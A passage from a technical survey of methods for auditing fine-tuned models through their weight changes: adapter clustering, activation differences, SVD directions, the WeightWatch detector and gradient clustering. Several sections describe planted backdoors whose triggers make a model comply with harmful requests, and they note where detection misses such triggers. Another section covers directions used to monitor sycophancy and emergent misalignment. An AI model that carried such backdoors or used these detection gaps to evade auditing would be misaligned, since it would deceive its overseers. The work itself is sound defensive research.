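Xu and colleagues computed the activation difference by giving the base model and the fine-tuned model the same five deliberately empty prompts, which asked for an appropriate response to an instruction but contained no real instruction. For each prompt, they took each model's last-layer activation vector at the last token and subtracted the base model's from the fine-tuned model's. They then averaged the five differences. The result has about 4,000 numbers, compared with about 20 million for the flattened adapter.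 The idea came from noticing that fine-tuned models sometimes produce text related to their training even when the prompt contains no specific task. For instance, a model trained on programming responded to an empty prompt with code for testing prime numbers.

These activation groups persisted through several changes in training. The average silhouette stayed at 0.62 when the number of examples per domain varied from 100 to 10,000, and was 0.57 when the number of passes through the data varied. It fell to 0.38 when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, varied. To identify a domain without a large reference fine-tune, Xu and colleagues trained a new adapter on just 20 examples from the domain and looked for its nearest neighbours by activation difference, which gave the right domain in 13 of 15 attempts. An analyst who suspects that an unknown model learned medicine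 could therefore make a small medical fine-tune and see how close the two are.

The method requires running both models on chosen inputs, so it could miss a backdoor, which may have little effect on five generic prompts.

### Artistic styles in image adapters

Grouping fine-tunes by their flattened LoRA weights sometimes works. In *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024) grouped adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 by artistic style. They trained 30 rank-16 adapters for each of 140 artists, using 15 randomly chosen paintings per adapter and different random seeds. The library contained 24 of the 30 adapters for each artist, or 3,360 in all. Two adapters for the same artist shared 37% of their paintings on average. The automatically written captions almost never contained an artist's name, so the adapters had to learn the style mainly from the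 pictures.

Liu and colleagues joined the B and A matrices into one long vector and used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce it to the 149 coordinates along which the library varied most. K-means with 140 clusters then reached an ARI of 97.3% on the library and 96.5% on adapters not used to build the coordinates. The best of six methods that analysed the original paintings scored 89.0% on the latter test. For photographs of buildings in 25 architectural styles, clustering the adapter weights gave an ARI of 99.3%.

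The quality of the grouping depended on which layers were used. On a separate set of adapters used for tuning the method, the feedforward (MLP) layers gave an ARI of 96.5%, and the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other, gave 94.8%. The cross-attention layers, which connect the image to the written prompt, gave only 67.3%. Using all the layers together gave 90.2%, so including the cross-attention weights made the grouping worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that cross-attention mostly reflects the meaning of the prompt, and the prompts in this experiment contained a random identifier instead of a word for the style. Adapters trained with the artist's name in the captions might show a different pattern.

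Liu and colleagues also tested placement with five new adapters per artist, trained on paintings that no library adapter had used. Searching the library by cosine similarity was about as accurate as comparing the original paintings, which an analyst would rarely have. When the new adapters were trained on three paintings instead of 15, they still clustered by artist, but the clusters shifted away from the matching ones in the library. To correct for this, the researchers trained a few extra adapters, each on three paintings by a known artist, and fitted a stretch and a shift for each coordinate, which improved retrieval by about 5%. With RoBERTa, the amount of data had made little difference to the clusters, so its effect seems to depend on the models and the coordinates.

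### Why the results disagree

The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| | *Knowledge is a Region* | Xu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Full deltas | B and A, flattened | B and A, flattened, then reduced by PCA |
| Fine-tunes per group | 20 | 3 | 24 |
| Training data within a group | Identical | No overlap | 37% overlap on average |
| Score | 98% accuracy | Silhouette of −0.043 | ARI of 96.5% |

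Placement accuracy can be high even when the silhouette is low, because accuracy depends only on which models are closest, not on how much closer they are. Suppose the cosine between any two fine-tunes is 0.05 if they come from the same domain and 0 if they don't. Taking distance as 1 − cosine, each model is 0.95 from the others in its domain and 1 from all the rest, so the silhouette is only 0.05. Placement by nearest neighbour is still always right, because every model's nearest neighbour comes from its own domain. With straight-line distance between vectors of length one, the silhouette is even lower, at 0.025. A cosine of 0.05 would nevertheless be far beyond chance, since two random vectors with 20 million entries typically have a cosine of about 0.0002 in absolute value.

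The score of −0.043 could arise even if adapters from the same domain were not systematically unlike each other. The *b* in the formula is the smallest of four average distances, one to each of the other domains. If all the distances were equal apart from random variation, *b* would usually be a little below *a*, making the silhouette slightly negative. Differences in length can have the same effect if the distance is Euclidean. For example, if all the updates are perpendicular, an update of length 2 is 2.83 from others of length 2 but 2.24 from those of length 1, which gives it a silhouette of −0.21.

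The choice of score probably does not explain the whole disagreement. Xu and colleagues also plotted their models with t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours together on a two-dimensional map, and the domains did not separate when they used flattened weights. However, a map of only 15 points depends heavily on its settings. Xu and colleagues did not report how often a flattened adapter's nearest neighbour came from the right domain, which would be a direct test.

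A second possible explanation is the use of raw LoRA factors, which can differ between identical updates and contain random starting values. RoBERTa's full deltas have neither problem. The mask result in *Delta Activations* weakly supports this explanation. The mask's roughly 8 billion entries correspond to the model's weights, so it shows where the model changed, regardless of how the factors store the change. It scored 0.190, well above the flattened factors. But the mask also discards the size and sign of every change and ignores 99% of the weights, so the improvement could have another cause. Xu and colleagues repeated their LLaMA experiment with full fine-tuning, but they reported only the score for activation differences, 0.63. They tested neither the full deltas nor the products BA.

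Raw factors cannot be the full explanation either, because the image adapters were grouped successfully. Liu and colleagues had eight times as many fine-tunes per group, which may have helped PCA separate style from noise. If each adapter's random starting values are independent, they point in a different direction in every adapter, whereas the changes due to an artist's style recur across that artist's 24 adapters. The coordinates along which a large library varies most should therefore reflect style more than the starting values. Consistent with this, new adapters drifted further from their matching clusters when the library had 560 adapters than when it had 3,360. Nobody has applied the same treatment to the language adapters, and with only three per domain, PCA would have little repetition to detect.

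Non-overlapping data looks like the weakest explanation. RoBERTa fine-tunes grouped by task family across different datasets, and image adapters were matched to the right artist even when they shared no paintings with the library. This evidence is indirect because it comes from other models and other kinds of data. The most informative next experiment, which takes little compute, would be to calculate the cosine between the products BA for the same 15 adapters and report both the silhouette and the nearest-neighbour accuracy. Repeating it with full fine-tuning would show how much of the difference comes from LoRA.

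### Robot skills

*PRISM* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot control, shows how small the cosines between related LoRA updates can be. The study used π0.5, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Tao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of six skills: picking up and placing objects, opening doors, turning knobs, pressing buttons, turning levers and moving the robot's base. They trained the adapters in one joint run, with each demonstration changing only the adapter for its own skill. They then compared the products BA rather than the factors B and A, because different pairs of factors can give the same product.

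The five skills that use the robot's hand had cosines between 0.05 and 0.16 with each other, while moving the base had a cosine of at most 0.043 with any of them. The grouping makes sense, but it is loose enough that its silhouette would be low. To check whether the pattern was an accident of one training run, Tao and colleagues trained a second set of 11 adapters that included the same six skills. The overall pattern held, and the cosines of the 15 shared pairs changed by 0.016 on average and by 0.050 at most. In the first set, however, the least similar pair of hand skills had a cosine only about 0.007 higher than the base's closest match, a gap smaller than the average change between the two sets. A single pair near the boundary could easily fall on the other side, so the evidence for treating base movement as an outlier is the consistent difference across many pairs.

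A smaller experiment suggests that updates for different tasks within one skill are far more alike than updates for different skills. Tao and colleagues trained separate adapters for three pick-and-place tasks and applied SVD to the stack of updates. The strongest direction accounted for 94.8% of the total squared size, compared with 26.5% for the six different skills. If the three updates were about equally long, 94.8% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.92 between each pair. But if one update were much longer than the other two, the percentage could be this high even if the updates pointed in different directions. Three tasks from one skill are also too few to show that other skills behave the same way, and Tao and colleagues describe this experiment as a pilot.

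Tao and colleagues next asked whether a model trained on longer tasks, such as putting an object in a sink and then turning on the tap, had reused the skills. They trained a single adapter on the longer tasks and looked for the weighted sum of the six skill updates that came closest to it. The best sum accounted for 56% of the adapter's squared size, and using 11 skills instead of six raised this only to 56.7%. When they randomly rotated the six skill updates, which preserved their sizes and singular values, the share fell to zero.

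This kind of analysis describes an unknown update as a combination of known ones, which can be more informative than assigning it to a single group. The random rotations rule out a match by chance, but they don't show how much of the 56% is specific to these skills, because any adapter trained on the same simulated robot may share some changes with them. A stronger comparison would use adapters trained on unrelated tasks in the same simulator. Tao and colleagues suggest that the other 44% probably contains whatever the longer tasks require beyond the separate skills, such as moving from one to the next.

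### Mixtures of training data

Developers often fine-tune on several kinds of data at once, and placing such a model in a single group hides part of its training. Xu and colleagues trained models on every pair of their five domains. They compared each mixed model's activation difference with those of the two single-domain models and with the sum of the two. The sum was the closest match in all ten cases. For maths and programming, the cosine was 0.73 with the sum, 0.70 with maths alone and 0.27 with programming alone. An analyst who looked only for the nearest single-domain model would have labelled this one maths and missed the programming.

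In principle, the same reasoning can give proportions. If the maths delta is (1, 0), the law delta is (0, 1) and an unknown delta is (0.6, 0.2), then the unknown is 0.6 of the maths delta plus 0.2 of the law delta, which suggests three parts maths to one part law. In practice, proportions are harder to infer because domains overlap, some change the weights more per example than others, and each domain's influence can vary during training. A developer who publishes only the final weights also leaves out the intermediate versions that would show this variation.

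*WARP* (2026) addresses the missing history by using model merging to simulate the path that training might have taken. It then extracts geometric features from the simulated path and converts them into an estimate of each domain's share of the training data. Unlike a nearest-neighbour search, this can describe a blend that no single library model matches. The domains still have to be defined beforehand, so any other kind of data would have no share of its own in the estimate.

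### Directions for a behaviour

The groups so far correspond to subjects, styles and tasks, but an auditor may be more interested in a trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A library of ordinary fine-tunes rarely has a group for that. The analyst can instead build a reference direction from two opposed fine-tunes:

1. Ask a model a set of simple questions with an instruction to be sycophantic, and save the answers.
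2. Ask the same questions with an instruction to be the opposite, and save those answers too.
3. Remove the instructions, and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of questions and answers.
4. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's, which gives w = θ₊ − θ₋.

Because the instructions are removed before training, each copy has to learn the trait itself and not just how to follow an instruction. Like centring, the subtraction cancels what both copies learned, such as the format of the answers or the subjects of the questions. But sycophantic answers may also be longer or more cheerful, and any such difference becomes part of w.

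To watch for the trait during later training, the analyst saves the weights at intervals and computes the cosine between w and the change since training began. A rising cosine suggests that the model is moving towards the trait. The method is useful when a model behaves well in every available test, because it doesn't require a prompt that provokes the behaviour.

Researchers have tried this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They built a direction for "evil" behaviour from opposed fine-tunes and compared it with the deltas of models trained on harmful or harmless datasets. The cosine similarity was generally higher for datasets that cause misalignment, with a few unexplained exceptions. Directions made from LoRA updates worked better for monitoring than those made from full fine-tuning, even though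 raw LoRA weights had grouped poorly by domain. These two findings are compatible because both deltas here come from planned training runs, and subtracting one from the other removes much of what would otherwise obscure the trait.

A single cosine gives an auditor little to act on, because it does not identify the examples responsible or the situations in which the model would misbehave. The direction also comes from behaviour that people already recognise as bad, so it might barely detect a subtler form of the trait. It might also miss a model that reaches a harmful decision by reasoning through a particular situation, if training did not give the model a general disposition toward such decisions.

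## Splitting one difference into directions and components

For many released models, no library of similar fine-tunes exists. Developers of chat models also tend to train several behaviours at once, such as refusing harmful requests, solving maths problems step by step and writing in a friendly tone. An analyst who has only the base model and the fine-tuned one can try to separate these behaviours by splitting the delta into directions, which SVD extracts from each weight matrix, or into components, such as layers, attention heads and neurons.

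### Splitting by direction

1. Subtract the base matrix from the fine-tuned one to get ΔW, and compute its SVD. Repeat this for every matrix of interest.
2. Keep the strongest directions of each ΔW.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on a varied set of inputs, and record how closely its activations align with each direction.
4. Group the directions that are nearly parallel in different layers, or that respond to the same inputs.

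Directions from different layers are comparable only if they belong to the same space. The attention output matrix and the down-projection (the last matrix in an MLP block) write to the token vector that all layers share, so an analyst can compare their output directions across layers. Their input directions correspond to the heads or neurons of a single layer and have no counterpart in other layers. To compare what the updates respond to, the analyst can use the input directions of matrices that read the shared vector, such as the query, key and value matrices.

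The signs of singular vectors are arbitrary, so *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) compares them by the absolute value of their cosine. The same measure suits grouping directions by angle. The analyst can instead group them by response, measuring how strongly each direction responds to each input and correlating the resulting lists of numbers. Two directions that both respond to poems and song lyrics but not to code probably belong to the same change, even if they point different ways.

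Zhong and Raghunathan's WeightWatch is the best-known version of the first three steps. It uses 20 output directions from each attention output matrix and 20 from each down-projection, or 40 per layer. As the model processes a conversation, WeightWatch computes the cosine between each token's activation at a layer and each of that layer's directions. It records the lowest and highest cosine for each direction over a large set of ordinary conversations, then flags any new conversation in which a cosine falls outside the range for its direction.

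The ranges widen as more conversations arrive, so false alarms become rarer. If ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the newest of *n* has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and a 1/*n* chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, that is 4%.

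### Planted backdoors and unlearned topics

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models with a planted backdoor, in nine set-ups that differed in training method and trigger type. In eight, it flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts containing the trigger. The false alarm rate stayed below 1% on both ordinary conversations and a set of exam questions.

The exception was a LoRA fine-tune that responded to any of three triggers: "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI". WeightWatch flagged only 67% of its triggered responses. Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary conversations and had widened the normal ranges. When they repeated the experiment with three rare strings, the share flagged before the model began its reply rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words therefore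 explain only part of the shortfall.

WeightWatch's results also depended on how cleanly the training data taught the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan first made their full fine-tunes with a small, inconsistent dataset, which left the models incoherent, and WeightWatch flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of responses for three types of trigger. After they retrained the models on cleaner data, it flagged 100%, 100% and 93%. The later figures may be more realistic, since malicious developers would presumably also want a coherent model.

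Five of the backdoored models came from another team, which had planted the triggers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. These models had learned to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger was present, so they are a good test of whether directions can separate two behaviours in one delta. For comparison, Zhong and Raghunathan measured the total distance between the activations of the base and fine-tuned models. In one of the five models, this distance flagged 72% of harmful prompts without the trigger but only 12% of those with it, so it mostly detected the refusal training. WeightWatch flagged every triggered prompt for that model. In another, a single direction separated triggered prompts from the rest whether or not the request was harmful. That direction was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an analyst who kept the top few would have missed it.

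Subtracting the base model was important. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights instead of the weight difference, they still caught every triggered prompt in two of the five models, but they caught only 7% in another, even with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

WeightWatch was also tested on three models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge or stop a model from producing certain content. It flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of responses to harmful requests from a model trained to break down when it receives them. It flagged only 36% for Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security.

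Removing the flagged directions from Zephyr-RMU's activations restored about 77% of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions, but this took looser settings that raised the false alarm rate to 8.5%. After the same treatment, the Harry Potter model mentioned the series again but named R. L. Stine as the author. Removing a direction that detects a change is therefore not always enough to undo the change. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the Harry Potter model's training had changed its beliefs more deeply.

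### Directions in released chat models

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested what they could learn from the directions without a known target, which the backdoor experiments had. They ran the same million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected those that aligned most and least with each direction. A language model then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten English words, and the researchers counted keywords in the summaries.

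Qwen had far more summaries that mentioned emoji than the other two models, while Llama had the most that mentioned mathematics. All three had a few about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested the models' use of emoji and step-by-step reasoning. They gave each model 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate and 30 competition maths problems, and counted how many of the maths answers contained the word "first".

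| | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries mentioning emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Replies containing emoji | 26% | 50% | 6% |
| Summaries mentioning "step" | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Maths answers containing "first" | 30% | 77% | 70% |

The directions correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest emoji user, which Zhong and Raghunathan believe nobody had documented. But OLMo used emoji four times as often as Llama despite having slightly fewer emoji summaries. The number of directions is therefore a useful lead, but it does not measure a behaviour's strength. The behavioural test covered only the fine-tuned models, so some of the difference in emoji use could come from the base models.

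OLMo's training data is public, so the summaries could also be checked against it. Midjourney content made up about 0.1% of the examples and appeared in the summaries of three directions, while politics made up 3.7% of the supervised examples and appeared in none. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that training on data does not guarantee that a model's behaviour will change, and they note that OLMo remained poor at school maths after training on many maths examples. But the summaries may also have missed some topics. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations were Chinese political essays, and the others included programming, Japanese translation and a question about the First World War. The ten-word summary described the text only as breaking off in mid-sentence.

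Zhong and Raghunathan need data to interpret the directions, though not to choose them, so the summaries cannot reveal a backdoor if none of the million conversations contains its trigger. They also interpret each direction separately and then count keywords, rather than clustering the directions into behaviours as step 4 would require.

### Why singular vectors can mix behaviours

SVD finds the perpendicular directions that account for as much of the weight change as possible, without using any information about behaviour. If two behaviours change the output along overlapping directions, SVD cannot return both directions, because the ones it returns must be perpendicular.

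Suppose fine-tuning taught a model to use emoji in reply to cheerful messages and numbered steps in reply to maths questions. Cheerful messages produce the activation (1, 0) and maths questions produce (0, 1). The emoji behaviour adds (1, 0) to the output, and the steps behaviour adds (0.6, 0.8). The two outputs have a cosine of 0.6, perhaps because both behaviours involve short lines. The matrix that produces both has rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), and its SVD is:

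| | Strength | Input direction | Output direction | Cosine with emoji output | Cosine with steps output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger piece | 1.26 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Smaller piece | 0.63 | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.45, −0.89) | 0.45 | −0.45 |

The larger piece contains what the two behaviours have in common, and the smaller one contains the difference between them, so neither corresponds to a single behaviour. The inputs that most strongly activate the larger piece would include both cheerful messages and maths questions, much like the mixture of topics in the Llama example. Removing its output direction would shrink both behaviours' outputs from length 1 to 0.45, which would also wrongly suggest that a single mechanism produces both. Grouping the pieces by the inputs they respond to would not separate the behaviours, since both pieces respond to both kinds of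 input.

The mixing is much weaker if one behaviour dominates. If the emoji behaviour is three times as strong as the steps behaviour, the larger piece's output direction has a cosine above 0.99 with the emoji output. The smaller piece's has a cosine of only 0.77 with the steps output, because SVD has removed most of what the steps output shares with the emoji output. SVD can therefore recover a single strong change, such as a backdoor, almost intact while distorting a weaker behaviour that overlaps with it.

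SVD can mix even behaviours that do not overlap if they are about equally strong. Suppose the outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 1.01 and 1, so that ΔW has rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1). SVD returns the two behaviours exactly. But if training noise adds 0.01 to each of the zeros, the singular vectors rotate by 32 degrees. With strengths of 2 and 1, the same noise rotates them by about half a degree. If the strengths are exactly equal, any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane is a valid answer, so the pair the software returns is arbitrary.

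In a matrix with thousands of dimensions, two directions of similar strength would mostly rotate within the plane they share. The plane is more reliable than either direction, so the analyst should compare directions of similar strength as a set. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares updates to models that process images and text this way, using the principal angles between the updates' leading input directions.

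To separate the behaviours within such a set, the analyst needs information from outside the delta. In the emoji example, the two behaviours and the two SVD pieces add up to exactly the same matrix, so the weights alone cannot determine which division is right. Multiplying ΔW by the activation of a typical cheerful message gives the emoji output directly, but the analyst must already have such a message. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the same point about weight matrices in general. Its method learns to split a matrix into simple pieces while learning the features in the model's activations, and ties each piece to a feature it reads or writes. The paper demonstrates this on individual matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B and leaves applying it to the change between a base model and its fine-tune for future work.

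### Splitting by component

The alternative is to keep the network's own divisions. The analyst gives each layer, head or neuron a change profile, a short list of numbers describing how its weights changed, and then clusters the profiles. A simple profile has three parts.

The relative size of the change is ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, where W is the base matrix, ΔW is the change to it, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Dividing by ‖W‖ keeps a component from appearing to have changed most just because its weights are large.

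For components that write to the shared vector, the direction of the weight difference ΔW can be taken as its strongest output direction. The analyst can also measure whether fine-tuning preserved the component's original directions. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) compares the 32 strongest directions of each matrix before and after fine-tuning, using an index that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

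**Effective rank.** This estimates how many directions the change uses. Divide each singular value of ΔW by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. If the values are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 1.18, because nearly all the change lies along one direction. Turkoglu and colleagues divide the effective rank by the largest rank the matrix could have, which makes matrices of different sizes comparable.

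To profile an attention head, the analyst takes its rows of the query, key and value matrices and the matching columns of the attention output matrix. In models where several heads share keys and values, the analyst profiles the shared rows separately. A neuron has only one row or column in each matrix, so its change in any one matrix has rank 1. Its profile consists of the size and direction of that change.

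The measurements need a common scale before clustering. Suppose three components have relative changes of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.02, and effective ranks of 40, 41 and 60. The ranks are much larger numbers, so they dominate the straight-line distance and make the first two components seem nearly identical, although one changed ten times as much as the other. Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation across components prevents this.

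The type of matrix can also determine the clusters. In full fine-tunes of image models, mostly ones built for satellite data, Turkoglu and colleagues found that MLP updates had a higher effective rank than attention updates in all 38 combinations of model and dataset, even after correcting for matrix size. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) reports mean effective ranks of 478 for attention and 1,522 for MLP matrices in a medical fine-tune. An algorithm given these profiles might only separate attention from MLP blocks, which the analyst could already do from the architecture. Clustering the two types separately avoids this.

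Several studies have measured parts of such a profile, but no published study appears to have clustered change profiles and recovered several distinct behaviours from one released model. The closest results are the directions that Zhong and Raghunathan interpreted one by one. Component profiles may also be too coarse, or divide the network in the wrong places. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a language model's weights into small learned pieces, reports that the pieces found in attention layers typically span several heads. That result is for a model's full weights, not the difference between two models, but if changes are organised similarly, profiling heads one at a time would split a single mechanism across several profiles.

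Individual neurons may be too small a unit for describing what a fine-tune added. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared an instruction-tuned model with its base to find the neurons and attention heads responsible for following instructions. Disabling a fairly small set of highly ranked neurons could make the behaviour collapse abruptly, but no single neuron accounted for it.

### Large changes that are not the new skill

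*Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear test of whether the components that changed most contain the new skill, because its method trains only one number per attention head. The method multiplies each head's output by 1 + β, where β starts at zero, and leaves all other weights unchanged. The change to each head is therefore β, with no direction or rank to consider.

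Oikarinen and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads, on four classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of news articles, the emotion in tweets, and whether a web address belongs to a phishing site. They trained on 100 examples at a time and averaged the results over ten random selections. Most heads that changed did so for only one dataset, but two heads in layer 15 received large positive values on all four.

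The researchers suspected that these two heads help the model learn from examples in its prompt, whatever the task. Disabling both in the original model reduced average accuracy across the four tasks from 70.7% to 66.8%, while doubling their output raised it to 71.7%. The heads may have changed every time because each training prompt contained ten solved examples. An analyst with only the phishing model would see two heavily changed heads and might conclude that they detect phishing.

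A head in layer 14 was a better candidate because it was the only one whose value rose significantly for phishing and not for the other tasks. When the model processed web addresses, this head attended only to the word "Phishing" among the labels in the prompt, whichever answer was correct. On the other datasets its attention showed no clear pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues identified the head by comparing four fine-tunes. An analyst with a single model cannot do this, but could train a few small reference models on unrelated tasks in the same format and discount the components that change in all of them.

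In larger models, too, the largest weight changes can be in different places from the largest activation changes. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, compared the maths and general chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They selected the 1% of channels (single outputs of a weight matrix) whose weights differed most, and the 1% whose activations differed most on a particular kind of question. For maths questions in English, the two sets shared only 4.7% of their channels. Two random sets would overlap by 1%, so weight change carried some information, but it missed more than 95% of the channels whose activations differed most.

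These two models share an ancestor, but neither is the base of the other, so their difference includes the effects of both models' training. A large difference in activations also does not prove that a channel contributes to the answer. Jin and colleagues' result therefore shows that two common ways of locating a skill disagree, but not which is right.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) used a measure closer to causal importance. They fine-tuned all the weights of four language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, and measured how much each layer's attention patterns and internal representations changed. They then estimated how much corrupting the signal along each connection between components would worsen the answer, and kept the 400 most important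 connections. The layers that changed most were largely different from those containing the most important components. As a check, they corrupted the selected connections directly, which damaged performance much more than corrupting the same number of random ones.

Their measurements track changes in the model's activity, which can shift in a late layer because of weight changes in an earlier one, so they are only indirect evidence about weight deltas. Still, there is reason to expect a similar mismatch in the weights, because fine-tuning may barely need to alter a component that already does most of what the task requires.

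### Narrow and broad training

Splitting a delta works best when the training was narrow. Suppose a matrix receives the same input vector *v* at every training step. Each step adds some output vector times vᵀ to the matrix, so the total change is ΔW = gvᵀ, where *g* is the sum of those output vectors. This update has rank 1, so SVD recovers its input and output directions exactly. Zhong and Raghunathan use this argument to explain why training on a single example produces such a simple update. A backdoor trigger is fairly close to this case, because the same few words recur in many examples. The full fine-tunes in their backdoor experiments used only 1,252 examples, about half of which contained the trigger.

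Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also leave recognisable directions. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applied SVD to the changes in CLIP's attention heads after fine-tuning on specialised image collections. A language model judged the descriptions of most directions relevant to the subject. After training on flower photographs, for instance, the strongest directions matched phrases such as "alpine flowers". Since each model had learned only one subject, the experiment does not test whether SVD can separate several. Liao and colleagues also stress that being able to interpret a direction does not show how much of the model's behaviour depends on it.

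Broader or harder tasks tend to spread the change over more directions. Turkoglu and colleagues compared two fine-tunes of the weather model Aurora, one at its original resolution and one at a finer one. At the finer resolution, effective rank rose from 15% to 53% of the maximum in attention matrices and from 14% to 76% in MLP matrices. Twenty directions per matrix would capture much less of such an update.

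Both ways of splitting can fail on the same delta. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) examined the difference between two versions of a 32-billion-weight model trained to write code by reinforcement learning. In each layer, the ten strongest directions accounted for only 10% to 19% of the squared change, and even a fifth of all the directions accounted for at most 80%. The change was also spread almost evenly over layers 2 to 63, so the layers formed no obvious groups either. Neither version was the base model, but an analyst may face similar difficulties when comparing a model with its base after broad training.

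Some leading directions can be meaningful even when the effective rank is high. The chat models that Zhong and Raghunathan studied had also learned from many kinds of data, and some of their directions still led to real behaviours. The main risk is missing behaviours, because those the analyst can identify may be a small part of what the training added. A direction near the cut-off may also be noise, unless its singular value exceeds what random changes would produce.

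Low effective rank does not guarantee a clean split, because behaviours can share directions on one side of a matrix but not on the other. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) compared two kinds of supervision for fine-tuning a language model for tutoring. The matrix that converts the model's final vector into next-token scores changed 18 to 30 times as much, relative to its size, as any of the 64 transformer layers. The changes that the two kinds of supervision made to that matrix shared 48.8% of their output directions, because both made the same answer options more likely, but only 3.3% of their input directions.

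If one model had learned both behaviours, grouping by output direction could merge them, while grouping by input direction could keep them apart. The reverse may hold for other pairs, such as giving shorter answers and giving more formal answers to the same questions. WeightWatch uses only output directions, so an analyst who wants to separate behaviours with similar effects should also examine the input directions.

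## Grouping training examples by the weight changes they cause

A finished delta is the sum of many small updates, each computed from a few training examples. Two behaviours can overlap in that sum even if they came from different examples. An analyst who has the training data, or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), can try to group the examples by their effects on the weights, which may separate behaviours that SVD of the finished delta would mix.

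### How single updates add up to the delta

A training example's gradient has one number per weight: the rate at which the model's loss (its error on that example) would rise if that weight increased. Plain gradient descent averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, multiplies the average by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. After T steps, the delta is

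Δθ = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T),

where g₁ is the average gradient of the first batch, g₂ of the second, and so on.

In the earlier example, SVD mixed an emoji behaviour with a numbered-steps behaviour when applied to the matrix with rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). If cheerful messages taught the model to use emoji and maths questions taught it to number its steps, the cheerful messages contributed a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the maths questions contributed one with rows (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). These contributions have a cosine of 0, so clustering the examples separates the behaviours. But if every training response contained both emoji and numbered steps, every gradient would contain the same mixture of the two behaviours, and clustering would not separate them.

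Contributions from different training examples can also cancel. If half the examples push a weight up and the other half push it down equally, the delta for that weight is zero, even though the individual gradients differ.

In practice, the contributions are not independent, because each gradient depends on the current weights, which earlier batches have changed. In *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) compared adding the deltas from fine-tuning on several tasks separately with training on all the tasks together. If each step uses the whole dataset, the results are identical after one step. After that, they differ by a term that grows with η² and depends on the loss's curvature, which is how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. In their experiments on seven image datasets, the gradients from the first five passes through the data all had a cosine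 above 0.8 with the gradient from the first pass. So, at least for these tasks, early gradients can be a reasonable guide to later ones.

*Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* proves that, in a single linear layer, each neuron's weight change is approximately a weighted sum of the inputs the layer received from the training examples. The error bound grows with the square of the learning rate.

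The order of the examples matters too. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the same examples in different orders, varying how many batches in a row came from one domain. Longer runs on one domain made the model forget more about the others. If each example contributed a fixed weight change, the order would not affect the total. They also used AdamW, which carries over momentum from earlier batches and rescales each weight's update, so a single step does not simply follow the current batch's gradient.

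### Early gradient clustering

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used gradients to look for the skills of a small language model with 19 million non-embedding weights. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, computed the gradient for each, and applied spectral clustering to the angles between the gradients. When they used 400 clusters, most clusters involved predicting the same token, usually for a consistent reason. The examples in one more abstract cluster all continued a numerical sequence, although the next token varied.

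The method places each token in one cluster, which assumes that predicting it takes only one skill. Michaud and colleagues considered this assumption unrealistic and called the method neither very principled nor scalable. The model they studied was trained from scratch, so the clusters describe its skills in general rather than what a fine-tune added.

### Gradient Atoms

Rosser's method, Gradient Atoms, allows each example to belong to several groups. The fine-tune of Gemma-3 4B described earlier was a rank-8 LoRA update to the query and value matrices in all 34 layers, with 2.2 million trainable weights. The procedure has five steps:

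1. Compute the gradient of each of the 5,000 training examples.
2. Compress each gradient from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800.
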